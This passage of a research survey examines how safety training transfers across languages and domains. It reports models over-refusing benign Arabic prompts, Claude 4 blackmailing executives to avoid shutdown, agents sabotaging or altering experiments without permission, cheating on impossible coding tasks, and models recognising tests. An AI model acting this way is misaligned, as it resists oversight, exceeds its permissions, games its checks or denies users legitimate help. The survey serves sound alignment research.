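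The evidence for the theory is indirect because Miao and colleagues compared neuron activity rather than gradients. They measured how strongly neurons in the shared pathway distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in each language. The measurements for English agreed with those for every other language in all three models they tested. Yet English-only training raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 15.2% to 23.4%, so this agreement did not predict even the direction of the change in behaviour.

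### Refusing harmful and harmless requests in Arabic

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, therefore tracked two rates across 130 training runs on five models. They tested each model on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 benign Arabic prompts.

When fine-tuned on refusals alone, three of the models refused more than 80% of benign prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Each step used 32 examples, so this took at most 320 refusals for the first three models and 960 for the other two.

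Adding ordinary helpful answers partly restored the models' ability to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. For each model, Zbib and colleagues selected the run that refused the fewest benign prompts among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts.

| Model | Refusals in the mixture | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 5% | 86.2% → 92.3% | 19.4% → 16.5% |
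| Fanar-1-9B | 20% | 74.7% → 90.0% | 28.8% → 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 79.6% → 92.8% | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 71.1% → 92.8% | 9.5% → 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 69.9% → 92.4% | 8.3% → 18.6% |

ALLaM and Fanar improved on both measures, though Fanar reached 90% in only two of three repeated runs. The other three models became safer but more annoying to use. An earlier abstract of the work, *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, attributed these results partly to the order of the training data, but the full paper found no clear benefit from any ordering.

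More refusals in the mixture made the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones steeper. Raising the share of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B's training mixture from 5% to 20% increased its refusal rate from 92.0% to 95.8% on harmful prompts and from 18.8% to 27.8% on benign ones. On this test set, the model refused about 48 more harmful prompts and about 970 more benign ones.

Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Qwen2.5-7B's selected run refused harmful prompts 22.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and benign prompts 10.3 points more often. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the change is an improvement only when answering a harmful request is at least 45 times as bad as refusing a benign one.

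The same data has a separate exchange rate for each of these two effects. Suppose 2,000 English refusals raise the refusal rate on harmful Hausa requests as much as 100 Hausa refusals would, but raise it on benign requests as much as 400 would. Each English refusal is then worth 0.05 Hausa refusals for the benefit and 0.2 for the damage, so no single number of Hausa refusals matches the English data on both measures.

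Further training can also raise one model's refusal rates and lower another's. After a round of DPO meant partly to discourage needless refusals, Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer benign prompts (13.7%) and fewer harmful ones (89.5%). Llama refused more of both (31.3% and 96.2%).

The Arabic study also measured transfer within one language. The harmful training prompts were translations into Modern Standard Arabic, but many people type Arabic in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.3% of harmful Arabizi prompts, up from 30.0%, and none of the five models reached 90%. The automatic judge was less reliable on Arabizi, agreeing with human labels only 77.5% of the time. *ATLAS* found that training on one language tends to help another more when they share a script, and script may matter here too.

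### The missing dose-response curve

No published study appears to measure how many English safety examples it takes to replace one example in another language. The Arabic study comes closest to a dose-response curve, with up to six mixtures per model, but all its training data was Arabic. Zbib and colleagues warn that their mixtures don't isolate the effect of the ratio, and they did not keep the exact number of examples in each.

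The other studies usually compare one amount of English data with one larger multilingual set, so they don't show how safety changes as only the target-language data increases. The developer with 200 Hausa refusals can't work this out from anything published so far.

The experiment would take only 75 training runs, fewer than the Arabic study used. It would combine each of five amounts of English data with each of five amounts of Hausa data, with three runs per combination. For each run, researchers would count the harmful requests the model fulfilled, the benign requests it refused and the incoherent answers it gave.

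Some extra runs should use the same amount of harmless English data without refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can itself change a model's safety, and *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how that change varies between languages. Without these runs, the researchers might attribute an effect to the English refusals that any English text would have had.

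The quality of the examples would also have to stay constant. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. A rate based on clean English data and rough Hausa translations could therefore be wrong by a factor of five from the difference in quality alone.

Data matched across languages is now easier to find. The training set from Neuwinger and colleagues expands 2,000 harmful English requests, with harmless counterparts, into 44 languages, so researchers could vary the language while keeping the underlying requests the same.

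## Advice conversations, documents and stories: Anthropic's work on blackmail by agents

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, used almost entirely chats to train Claude 4 to behave safely. In 2025 it found that this training had not carried over well to agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email account. In simulated companies, Claude 4 models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down.

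Anthropic later compared several kinds of data that might fix the problem. A small set of chats in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size modelled on the tests. That exchange rate is far above one, the maximum that the mixture law for fine-tuning allows, but it depends heavily on which data the advice is compared with.

### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people

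Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions tell it to serve American interests. It then reads emails showing that an executive named Kyle will replace it that afternoon with a system that has the opposite goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers closed off the honest options. For example, the emails imply that colleagues have failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody can reach the rest of the board. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of 100 runs, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%.

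*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The researchers used three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Their main measure is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, averaged over the three tests, and it was 22% for Sonnet 4. The original blackmail rate of 79% can't be part of that average, because it alone would bring the average to at least 26%, so the later tests must have used different prompts or settings.

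Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in Claude's safety training explains such behaviour better than accidental rewards during training do. The safety training contained almost no tool use, so Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, including science fiction in which they turn on people. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly continuing a story about some other AI.

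Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that a scaled-down version of the safety training, run on a smaller model, reduced misbehaviour only slightly, and that the improvement levelled off early. Adding more of the existing safety data would therefore hardly have helped.

### Thirty million tokens of practice and three million of advice

The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the model had an unethical way to reach its goal and didn't take it. This reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%.

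Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. The reward model in the study of ten languages had a similar problem with low-resource languages. A shortage of data in a domain can therefore affect the model that scores responses as well as the model being trained.

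Changing the responses helped far more. The researchers generated them with added instructions telling Claude to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty and oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. Claude declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on about 29 million tokens of these transcripts reduced misalignment to about 3%, and 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

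In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the risks, declines to choose a number and suggests ways to speed up human decisions. Claude has no tools, and nothing threatens its goals.

| Data added to Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment |
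|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked even though it consists of chats without tool use, like most of the earlier safety data, so the lack of tools can't be the only cause of the original failure. The older chats may also have had too few hard choices between a goal and a rule, or too little explanation of why one option was better.

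### What the figure of 28 depends on

The figure comes from dividing 85 million tokens by 3 million. It is a per-token exchange rate that uses the scenarios with ethical reasons as the target data and matches the two datasets at 1% misalignment. Changing any of these choices changes the rate.

Reducing misalignment to 3% took 29 million tokens of scenarios. Nobody reported how much advice would do the same, but we can estimate it, because misalignment was 22% with no advice data and 1% with 3 million tokens. If each token of advice removes the same number of percentage points, reaching 3% takes 2.7 million tokens, a rate of 11 scenario tokens per advice token. If each token removes the same fraction of the remaining misalignment, it takes 1.9 million, a rate of 15.

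The same two assumptions give the ranges in the table below. The last two rows are for a version of the advice data without its final rewriting step, and this version is assumed to have had 3 million tokens too.

| Advice data | Compared with | Misalignment matched | Exchange rate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Scenarios with ethical reasons | 1% | 28 |
| Full version | Scenarios with ethical reasons | 3% | 11 to 15 |
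| Full version | Scenarios with good behaviour only | 1% | 30 to 80 |
| Without rewriting | Scenarios with good behaviour only | 19% | about 4 |
| Without rewriting | Scenarios with ethical reasons | 19% | 0.7 to 1.5 |

The range of 30 to 80 is a long extrapolation from a single dose, which got no lower than 15%. If the benefit of those scenarios levels off, no amount of them would reach 1%, and there would be no exchange rate.

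Even the exchange rate of 28 is sensitive to rounding, because the scenario curve is nearly flat there. If the true misalignment rate after advice training was 1.5% rather than 1%, about 64 million tokens of scenarios would match it under the second assumption, and the exchange rate would be 21. If the true misalignment rate was 0.5%, the exchange rate would be about 40.

The comparison also depends on whether we count tokens or examples. The scenario transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each, so 85 million tokens is about 28,000 transcripts. The power-grid conversation, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, has roughly 1,200 tokens. If that length is typical, the advice data has about 2,500 conversations, and each is worth about 11 scenario transcripts.

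Rewriting the answers makes the largest difference. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted and improved a user's question, then answered it with instructions that included part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation against the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Misalignment rose from 1% to 19% when the answers weren't rewritten, and to 2%, which was within the margin of error, when the questions weren't improved.

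Most of the advantage of the advice data therefore depends on having one model edit the answers. The scenarios with ethical reasons also came from a model with extra instructions, but the detailed account doesn't mention rewriting them. (The shorter account uses the word "rewriting", apparently to mean the extra instructions.) So the fairest comparison we can make from the published numbers is the last row of the table, where a token of advice is worth about as much as a token of scenario data.

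The researchers could separate the value of advice from the value of careful editing by rewriting the scenario responses in the same way and training on several amounts of each kind of data. If 3 million tokens of rewritten scenarios also brought misalignment down to 1%, the choice between advice and test-like scenarios would hardly matter on these tests.

### Behaviour outside the three tests

The choice of training data did matter in a broader check. Kutasov and colleagues tested their experimental models with an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misalignment in the audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score, better even than the one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios. We can't calculate exactly how much scenario data would equal the advice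 on this measure, because no tested amount matched it.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic didn't train on those scenarios.

A model trained on thousands of near-copies of a test may also learn to recognise it. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. But the Haiku 4.5 system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, omits the full results of an expanded set of such tests because the model's outputs often stated that it was being tested. Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Some of the drop from 22% to 1%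 with scenario data might therefore be due to the model recognising the test rather than behaving better. This is less of a concern with advice conversations, which look much less like the tests.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar experiment, in which training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice conversations improved its behaviour on all four safety tests, two of which involved tools. Because the training data had no tool use, it sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This can make a model seem safer than it is, since it can't blackmail anyone by email if it can't send email. A developer should therefore check that an agent can still do its job before counting less misbehaviour as a safety gain. Mixing in ordinary training data helped to preserve the model's abilities.

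An agent that does well on the blackmail test can still misbehave in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios, including one in which an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment it has to run. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20. Each time, the model told the team what it had done. The researchers were searching for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

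### Documents about Claude and stories about AI

If Claude blackmails people because of what it learned about AIs in pretraining, training it on better material about AIs might help. Kutasov and colleagues generated articles, blog posts and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, as well as stories in which AIs behave well. They trained a base model, one that has only been pretrained, on this material, then on a small, general set of chats. The stories weren't written to resemble the blackmail test, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

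Just 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misalignment. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection that emphasised stories cut it from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

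The stories describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. The researchers wanted to show an AI that sets boundaries, handles criticism well and stays calm. They aren't sure whether these details matter or whether any story about a kind, ethical AI would work.

Blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The amount of data may not explain all of this fall, because the smaller collections also had a somewhat different mix of documents. Kutasov and colleagues expect the effect of this difference to be small.

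We can't tell how much advice data the documents are worth, because the experiments used different starting models and measures. The advice experiments started with Sonnet 4, which already had safety training, and measured an average over three tests. The experiments that reached 25% and 19% started with a base model and measured only blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents with training on chats that had the same content. They turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks a suitable question and the assistant answers with the document's information. Models trained on the documents recalled facts about the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and made up fewer. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values, so the documents seem to help mainly by teaching knowledge.

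Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a larger gap when they taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to consider animal welfare. It scored 77% on their test after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers. But the document-trained model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million, so the amount of data could explain the entire gap. The advantage of documents also disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

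In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the benefit of documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training was designed to make models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Unrelated training is a harder test of whether the benefit lasts.

Some stories also have negative value as alignment data, because training on them makes an assistant less safe. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on very short stories about helpers who start giving harmful advice after someone insults them. The models' assistants then did the same in conversation.

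### Documents that make chat data more valuable

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied documents and chats together in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Their method trains a model first on generated documents that discuss the spec, then on chats that demonstrate the behaviour.

In one experiment, the researchers first trained two copies of a model on documents explaining why an assistant prefers some cheeses, such as cream cheese, to others, such as Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American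 political opinions. What a model learns from an example can therefore depend on the documents it was trained on earlier.

For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. The chats that followed were single-turn. In testing, the model was in charge of a company's email and had a chance to do harm to avoid being replaced.

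| Model | Misalignment before | After chats with written reasoning | After documents and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues then varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer chats to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the chats had no written reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did.

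These figures are multipliers, so they don't show how many tokens of documents replace one chat. If the documents make 1,250 chats as good as 50,000, they replace 48,750 chats, or about one for every 840 tokens. The multipliers also leave out the cost of producing the 41 million tokens of documents and training on them.

A multiplier of 60 can apply only to small amounts of chat data. The largest set had 80,000 chats, and a sixtieth of that is about 1,330, barely more than the smallest set. With enough chats that included written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment even without the documents. The documents may stop adding anything at that point, or the test may be too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues used only one random seed for this comparison, so they can't say how much the multipliers would vary between training runs.

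The agentic tests also applied the method later in training than it was designed for. In a discussion of *Model spec midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, the researchers explained that the documents would normally come before any chat training. For these tests they used models that already had chat training, to see whether the method could improve finished models.

### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

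In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. From the beginning of pretraining, one model was also trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of generated documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well, and another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. For a third, they removed most discussion of AI from the ordinary text.

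The researchers tested the models on 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that they had deliberately not used to generate documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

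| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement was almost as large on the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular situations. But those questions had the same format, and choosing the better of two options is much easier than avoiding misbehaviour while working as an agent. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic agentic tests.

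The effect weakened after further training but didn't disappear. All the models were fine-tuned on the same 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and then went through preference training. After that, with a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI, so they may have had little effect on these questions.

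Adding 500 million tokens of documents at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout. After chat training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% with the smaller, later set and 13.2% with the larger one. An exchange rate for documents therefore depends on when the model reads them.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, got a different answer about timing. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a constitution, into about 10% of pretraining documents. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same comments, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. Models trained on the comments throughout did 19 percentage points better on moral dilemmas involving AI, though the advantage was only about 4 points for smaller models trained on less text. Models trained on them only near the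 end were better at resisting jailbreaks. Developers therefore can't assume that adding data late will always be as efficient as it was for Tice and colleagues.

The most direct check on agents found almost no benefit. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, then on tasks such as maths and code. A second model was trained on the documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither kind. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI cautions that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that other kinds of documents might work better.

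Documents don't seem to solve some other problems. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure when the bad examples involve reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it.

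### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

Developers can also make chat data more useful for agents by changing its format. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments for reinforcement learning, in which users make harmful requests or try to get past a model's safeguards. They added tool descriptions and used longer, more varied system prompts, which set out the model's role and instructions. They left the users' messages unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them.

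Misbehaviour on the three agentic tests fell faster during training when these environments were mixed in than with the simple chats alone. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that this "substantially" reduced misalignment, but its results section describes a "small but significant" improvement in how quickly the model got better. The paper does not report how much of one kind of environment is worth a given amount of the other.

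*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) also reports gains beyond the training domains. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the tools and the new system prompts were added together, so either could have caused the improvement. Training one model with only the tools and another with only the new prompts would show whether the simpler change, adding tool descriptions, is enough.

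## Health conversations and cheating in code: OpenAI's single-domain experiment

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model for good behaviour in health conversations made it less likely to cheat on programming tasks. These two domains differ in topic, task and kind of misbehaviour, whereas Anthropic's advice conversations at least resembled the blackmail tests in presenting ethical dilemmas. The results can't be used to calculate how much health data is worth a given amount of programming data, but the controls give good evidence about what made the health conversations valuable.

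### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The training data consists of synthetic conversations. For each one, the researchers gave a language model a description of one of fifteen traits and one of twelve domains, and had it write a realistic situation that would test the trait. The traits include truthfulness, fairness, corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown) and "downside-aware planning", which means spotting hazards early and preferring reversible steps. The domains include health, law, education, music and mathematics.

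The same trait can look different in two domains. Truthfulness might mean correcting an unsupported medical claim in a health conversation, or separating measured results from assumed ones in a scientific conversation. The researchers asked for hard cases, with competing values or uncertain facts, in which neither a blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough. Each conversation comes with a rubric that lists what a good response should do and which mistakes it should avoid, and training rewards the model for meeting it.

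Jagadeesh and colleagues started every reinforcement learning run from the same model and used the same amount of computation for each. The baseline run used only OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. In the main experiment, the new conversations replaced 5% of that mixture.

On held-out conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also improved on tests unrelated to the new dataset. It beat the baseline on 44 of these 53 tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, scheming, safety and health, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant.

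### Training on health alone

The training data spanned twelve domains, so some of the outside tests probably covered familiar topics. To measure transfer more cleanly, the researchers trained another model in which the 5% was all health conversations, again with rewards for beneficial behaviour. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. The average gain was 11.3 points. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues say the result initially surprised them.

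The table shows four of the 19 results. Higher scores are better on every test, and "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

| Test | Baseline | Health conversations added | Gain in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 3.7 | No (p = 0.27) |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 | Yes (q = 0.0086) |
| Avoiding deception in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 | 6.8 | Yes (q = 0.0047) |
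| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 | Yes (q = 0.0027) |

An impossible coding task has no honest solution, so a model can pass its checks only by cheating. The gain on these tasks is by far the largest of the four, but the trained model's score is still low. If the score is the share of tasks without cheating, the model cheated on 60% of them.

The gain is also imprecise. The q-value of 0.0027 (a p-value corrected for multiple tests) implies a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 17 points on either side of the 26.4. For general misalignment, the same calculation gives a range from about 3 points worse to 10 points better. Neither range accounts for differences between training runs, because the published errors reflect only the sampling of test questions.

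A second test makes the effect on cheating harder to judge. The researchers gave the multi-domain model and the baseline impossible coding tasks again, to check whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. This time, the two models misbehaved about equally often, at rates of 49.7% and 47.3%. The size of the improvement therefore seems to depend on how the test is set up or scored, even when the kind of task stays the same.

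The average gains from training on health conversations (11.3 points) and on a mixture of all twelve domains (9.1 points) were measured on different tests, so they don't show that health conversations work better. Of the 53 tests of the multi-domain model, 16 use data from real users, and the average gain on those was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 must have been about 11.5 points, slightly more than the 11.3 from health conversations.

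The impossible coding tasks allow a fair comparison because both models were tested on them. The health-only model scored 0.400, and the multi-domain model scored a similar 0.364, leaving out the few tasks that it or the baseline refused. On this one test, health conversations seem to have been worth about as much as the same amount of mixed data.

### The reward carried the value

Two controls help explain where the gains came from. In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the 5% and kept the rest. The model still improved on tests of health and mental health, including ones that use rubrics written by doctors, so good behaviour also transferred from other domains to health.

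For the second control, OpenAI trained a model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of beneficial behaviour. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, and every q-value was at least 0.75. With the original reward, seven of the ten gains were significant.

The second control also rules out the possibility that removing 5% of the standard data caused the improvement. Both models lost the same 5%, but only the one with the beneficial-behaviour reward clearly improved.

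The benefit came from the reward rather than the topic of the prompts, since the same conversations helped a good deal with one reward and hardly at all with the other. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from the responses in the data, but in reinforcement learning it learns from how its own responses are scored. A developer calculating an exchange rate between domains should therefore specify the rubric as well as the number of conversations, because a figure such as "1,000 health conversations" means little without it.

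The researchers ran this control, which rewards general helpfulness, only on the multi-domain data and not on the health conversations alone. A different result there would be surprising, but the claim that reward explains the health-only result is still an inference.

An earlier OpenAI study of training on documents about AI shows why such controls are necessary. Documents about well-behaved AIs raised alignment scores on chat tests above the baseline, but documents about misbehaving AIs raised them by a similar amount. Without the second set of documents, the first result would have looked like evidence that models learn good behaviour from descriptions of it.

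Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also produce good behaviour more broadly. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that they had trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

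The researchers removed anything about weapons from the harassment set and anything about misinformation from the illegal-acts set, then tested the models on those categories. The narrowly trained models were significantly safer than the helpful-only model, both on those categories and on a general safety test.

Keeping the prompts fixed, Del Pinal and colleagues also had another model revise the responses according to one of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to people. All four produced transfer, but they ranked differently on the broad and narrow training sets. The constitution that works best when the training data covers every kind of harm may therefore be a poor choice when the data covers only one.

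The health conversations in OpenAI's experiment may have taught some of the same behaviour that the coding tasks required. One of the fifteen traits, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. This is close to a description of not cheating on a coding task. If the health conversations included this trait, the model had practised the behaviour it needed for coding, but in a different setting.

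Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their training and tests may share such features, and they regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis. A harder test would leave some traits, as well as some domains, out of the training. They trained on all fifteen traits, so their results don't show whether training for fairness, for example, makes a model more truthful.

### Refusals, ability and recognising tests

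The multi-domain model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate nearly doubled, but only from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused. The multi-domain model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11.0 points. However, seven of the 20 are the dataset's own trait tests, which closely match the training, and the average gain on the other 13 is 6.1 points. There is almost no gain on scheming and none on deception in the chain of thought.

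This check did not cover the health-only model, so extra refusals might explain some of its 6.8-point gain on deception. They are less likely to explain its coding result, because the multi-domain model refused fewer of the impossible coding tasks than the baseline did (1.7% compared with 3.4%).

The trained model might also have become better at recognising tests. But the multi-domain model did better on 14 of the 16 tests based on real users, where the prompts look like ordinary use, so recognition can't easily account for the whole effect. The average gain on these tests was 3.6 points, less than a third of the gain on the others. The baseline may already have behaved well on most real prompts and had less room to improve, or some of the larger gains may depend on the other tests looking artificial.

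The multi-domain model also became more capable, which is more puzzling. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 71.5% to 76.2%. It is hard to see why replacing 5% of the data with conversations about honesty and fairness would improve programming by seven points. Careful habits may help with code. The two training runs may also have differed by chance, which could then have contributed to the alignment gains too. Repeating each run a few times would show whether chance explains the differences.

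### What an exchange rate would need

To turn the coding result into an exchange rate, we would need to know how much coding data it takes to raise the score from 0.136 to 0.400. The experiment doesn't show this, because no model was trained on coding tasks with a reward for admitting that the task is impossible.

The published results are consistent with each of three cases. If replacing 1% of the standard data with such coding tasks also gave a score of 0.400, the health conversations, at 5%, would have an exchange rate of 0.2. If reaching that score took 10% coding tasks, the rate would be 2. If coding tasks never got the score above 0.35, there would be no rate to report.

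The experiment also used only one dose, 5% health conversations, so it doesn't show whether 1% would have done nearly as well or 10% would have done better, and it gives no marginal rate either. Because the dose is a share of the training rather than a number of conversations, a developer couldn't use it to compare the cost of writing health rubrics with the cost of building coding tasks.

Del Pinal and colleagues come a little closer, because their broad and narrow sets each have 500 safety examples. Comparing the two on questions about weapons shows whether harassment examples are worth more or less than the same number of mixed ones. It can't show how much more or less, because each set was tested at only one size.

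Outside researchers could now run the missing experiments, because Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the multi-domain experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* and published their code, data and trained models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on 3,200 prompts, with 16 responses to each prompt, for a total of 51,200 responses. As in the original, the model improved on trait tests in held-out domains and on separate alignment tests, and it became harder to steer into bad behavior with a harmful prompt.

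The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Either way, the same conversations would help a developer less if they started with a better model, and an exchange rate measured on GPT-OSS-20B might not apply to its successor.

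### Whether alignment is one quantity

If all alignment tests measured a single underlying quantity, a developer could work out once how much alignment data in one domain is worth in another, and use that figure for deception, cheating and everything else. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a quantity in the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests.

For each pair of tests, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance would produce, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. So the tests have something in common, but on average a model's rank on one does little to predict its rank on another.

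They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination, called the first component, captured 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. When they left out one test at a time and used the first component of the others to predict its result, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288. The correlation fell to 0.165 after they removed the effect of general ability.

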